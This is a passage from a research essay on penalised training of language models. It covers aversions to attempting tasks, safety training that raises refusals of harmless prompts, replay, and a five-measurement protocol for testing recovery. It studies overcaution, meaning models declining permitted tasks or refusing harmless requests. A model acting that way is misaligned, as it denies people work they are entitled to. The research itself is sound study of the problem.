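They explain this with a simple linear network that learns the patterns in its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a pattern of strength σ reduces the network's error by σ². But it also gives the noise something new to disrupt, which adds 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the network's width and γ² is the variance of the noise. The net change is

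(2dγ² − σ)σ.

Learning a strong pattern lowers the disturbed network's error despite the noise, but once training reaches patterns whose strength σ is less than 2dγ², further training raises the error. For example, if 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 1 lowers the error by 0.5, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06.

A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces this damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task. Even with the best learning rate for the new task, some of the small models eventually did worse both on that task and on ordinary text. The researchers did not see the effect in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and they did not test reinforcement learning. If long penalised training had a similar effect, a correction might restore the penalised skill but weaken others.

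Resets are the usual remedy in deep reinforcement learning, but resetting a whole language model would also erase its ability to use language. A developer can instead return to an earlier copy. If the penalised training used LoRA, removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. Either way, the model loses everything useful it learned in the meantime. A compromise is to average the new weights with the old ones, which was part of Liu and colleagues' remedy for their overtrained model.

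### Corrections that are too narrow or spread too far

A correction may work only under the prompts a developer used for it, as with renewal in animals, so training in varied contexts should help. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) tested this across harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. A model first learned by imitation in three harnesses, then by reinforcement learning in only one. Its performance in the others did not fall significantly, even in a harness that neither stage had used. On one benchmark, the score in a harness not used for reinforcement learning rose from 56.4 to 61.4 or 66.9, depending on which harness the reinforcement learning used. However, the study measured competence, and willingness to attempt a task might not carry over as easily.

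The opposite problem is that a correction can also make a model less likely to decline when it should. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with safety refusals in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They measured how similarly two prompts affect a network's weights and found that harmful prompts and similarly worded harmless ones had similar effects throughout safety training. Learning to refuse the harmful prompts therefore increased refusals of the harmless ones. Teaching a model to answer the harmless prompts can likewise make it answer some harmful ones.

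Lu and colleagues trained the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently before teaching it to refuse. This reduced mistaken refusals while largely keeping the safety benefits. The same approach might help a model that declines both easy and hard questions, since Che and colleagues traced that collapse to a readout that both kinds of question shared. Rewarding every attempt would bring back answers to the easy questions but also encourage guessing on the hard ones.

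Later training can also undo a successful correction. Sheikh found that replay, mixing a few old training examples into new training, can prevent this kind of loss. In a gentler version of the instruction training, the drilled copy lost 13.1 points more than the once-trained copy. When 2 of every 32 examples were the copy's own earlier mathematics solutions, the difference was 1.1 points. Sheikh did not test replay in the harsher versions.

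The timing of replay can matter too. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, mixing a model's own general responses into the training from the start preserved both its score on difficult science questions and the new behaviour the training was meant to teach. Adding the same responses afterwards restored the score but weakened the new behaviour. The second result came from a separate run, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Ordinary training after a correction could similarly weaken the correction, or whatever remains of the aversion.

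### A test protocol

A developer could run the penalty-reversal experiment suggested for Prasad's grid on a language model, replacing the two corridors with two families of tasks. The developer would penalize one copy of the model heavily for mistakes in one family, and a control copy lightly for mistakes in both. Both copies would then get the same light penalty, low enough to make attempts worthwhile at their current accuracy. The developer would take five measurements to find out whether the heavy penalty has left a lasting aversion and what kind of correction it needs.

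1. Attempt rate. Measure how often each copy attempts tasks in both families before any corrective training. If a copy declines every time, sampling says little, since no attempts in 500 samples is compatible with any rate below about 0.6%. When a single token decides whether the model attempts the task, its probability gives a much more precise answer.

2. Forced accuracy. Remove the option to decline and measure how often each copy succeeds. If a copy stops early, let it continue, as Sheikh did. High accuracy shows that the skill survives, but low accuracy does not show that it is gone.

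3. Updates to recover. Retrain one version of each copy with on-policy reward and another on identical worked answers, written by the model before the penalties. Count the updates until the penalised copy matches the control in attempt rate and forced accuracy. If it recovers slowly with reward but quickly with worked answers, it probably lacked successful attempts. If it is slow with both, it may have lost the skill or become harder to train. Teaching both copies an unrelated new task would help to separate these possibilities, because a lost skill should not slow that learning.

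4. Behaviour in untrained contexts. Restore the option to decline and test both copies with the original penalised prompts, new wordings and, if they use tools, a different harness. Include tasks that they should still decline. If the penalised copy avoids the tasks again only under some prompts, the correction was too narrow.

5. Behaviour after unrelated training. Once the copies match, give both the same ordinary instruction training and repeat the first two measurements. A fall in the penalised copy's attempt rate that does not occur in the control would mean that the correction was fragile. A fall only in forced accuracy would suggest a problem like the one in Sheikh's drilled copies.

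The third measurement also needs a model that never had the skill, to distinguish an erased skill from a suppressed one. Most language models have already seen some mathematics and programming, so the penalised family would have to use a new skill, such as Sheikh's multiplication in base 7. The developer would teach the skill to both copies before introducing the penalty and keep an untaught copy for comparison.

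The developer should repeat the whole experiment with several training runs, not just many test questions. Sheikh's confidence intervals covered differences between test problems, but the damage still varied almost fivefold between sets of repeated solutions. It would also be sensible to choose the recovery thresholds in advance. Sheikh did this for 70 predictions, and 17 were at least partly wrong.
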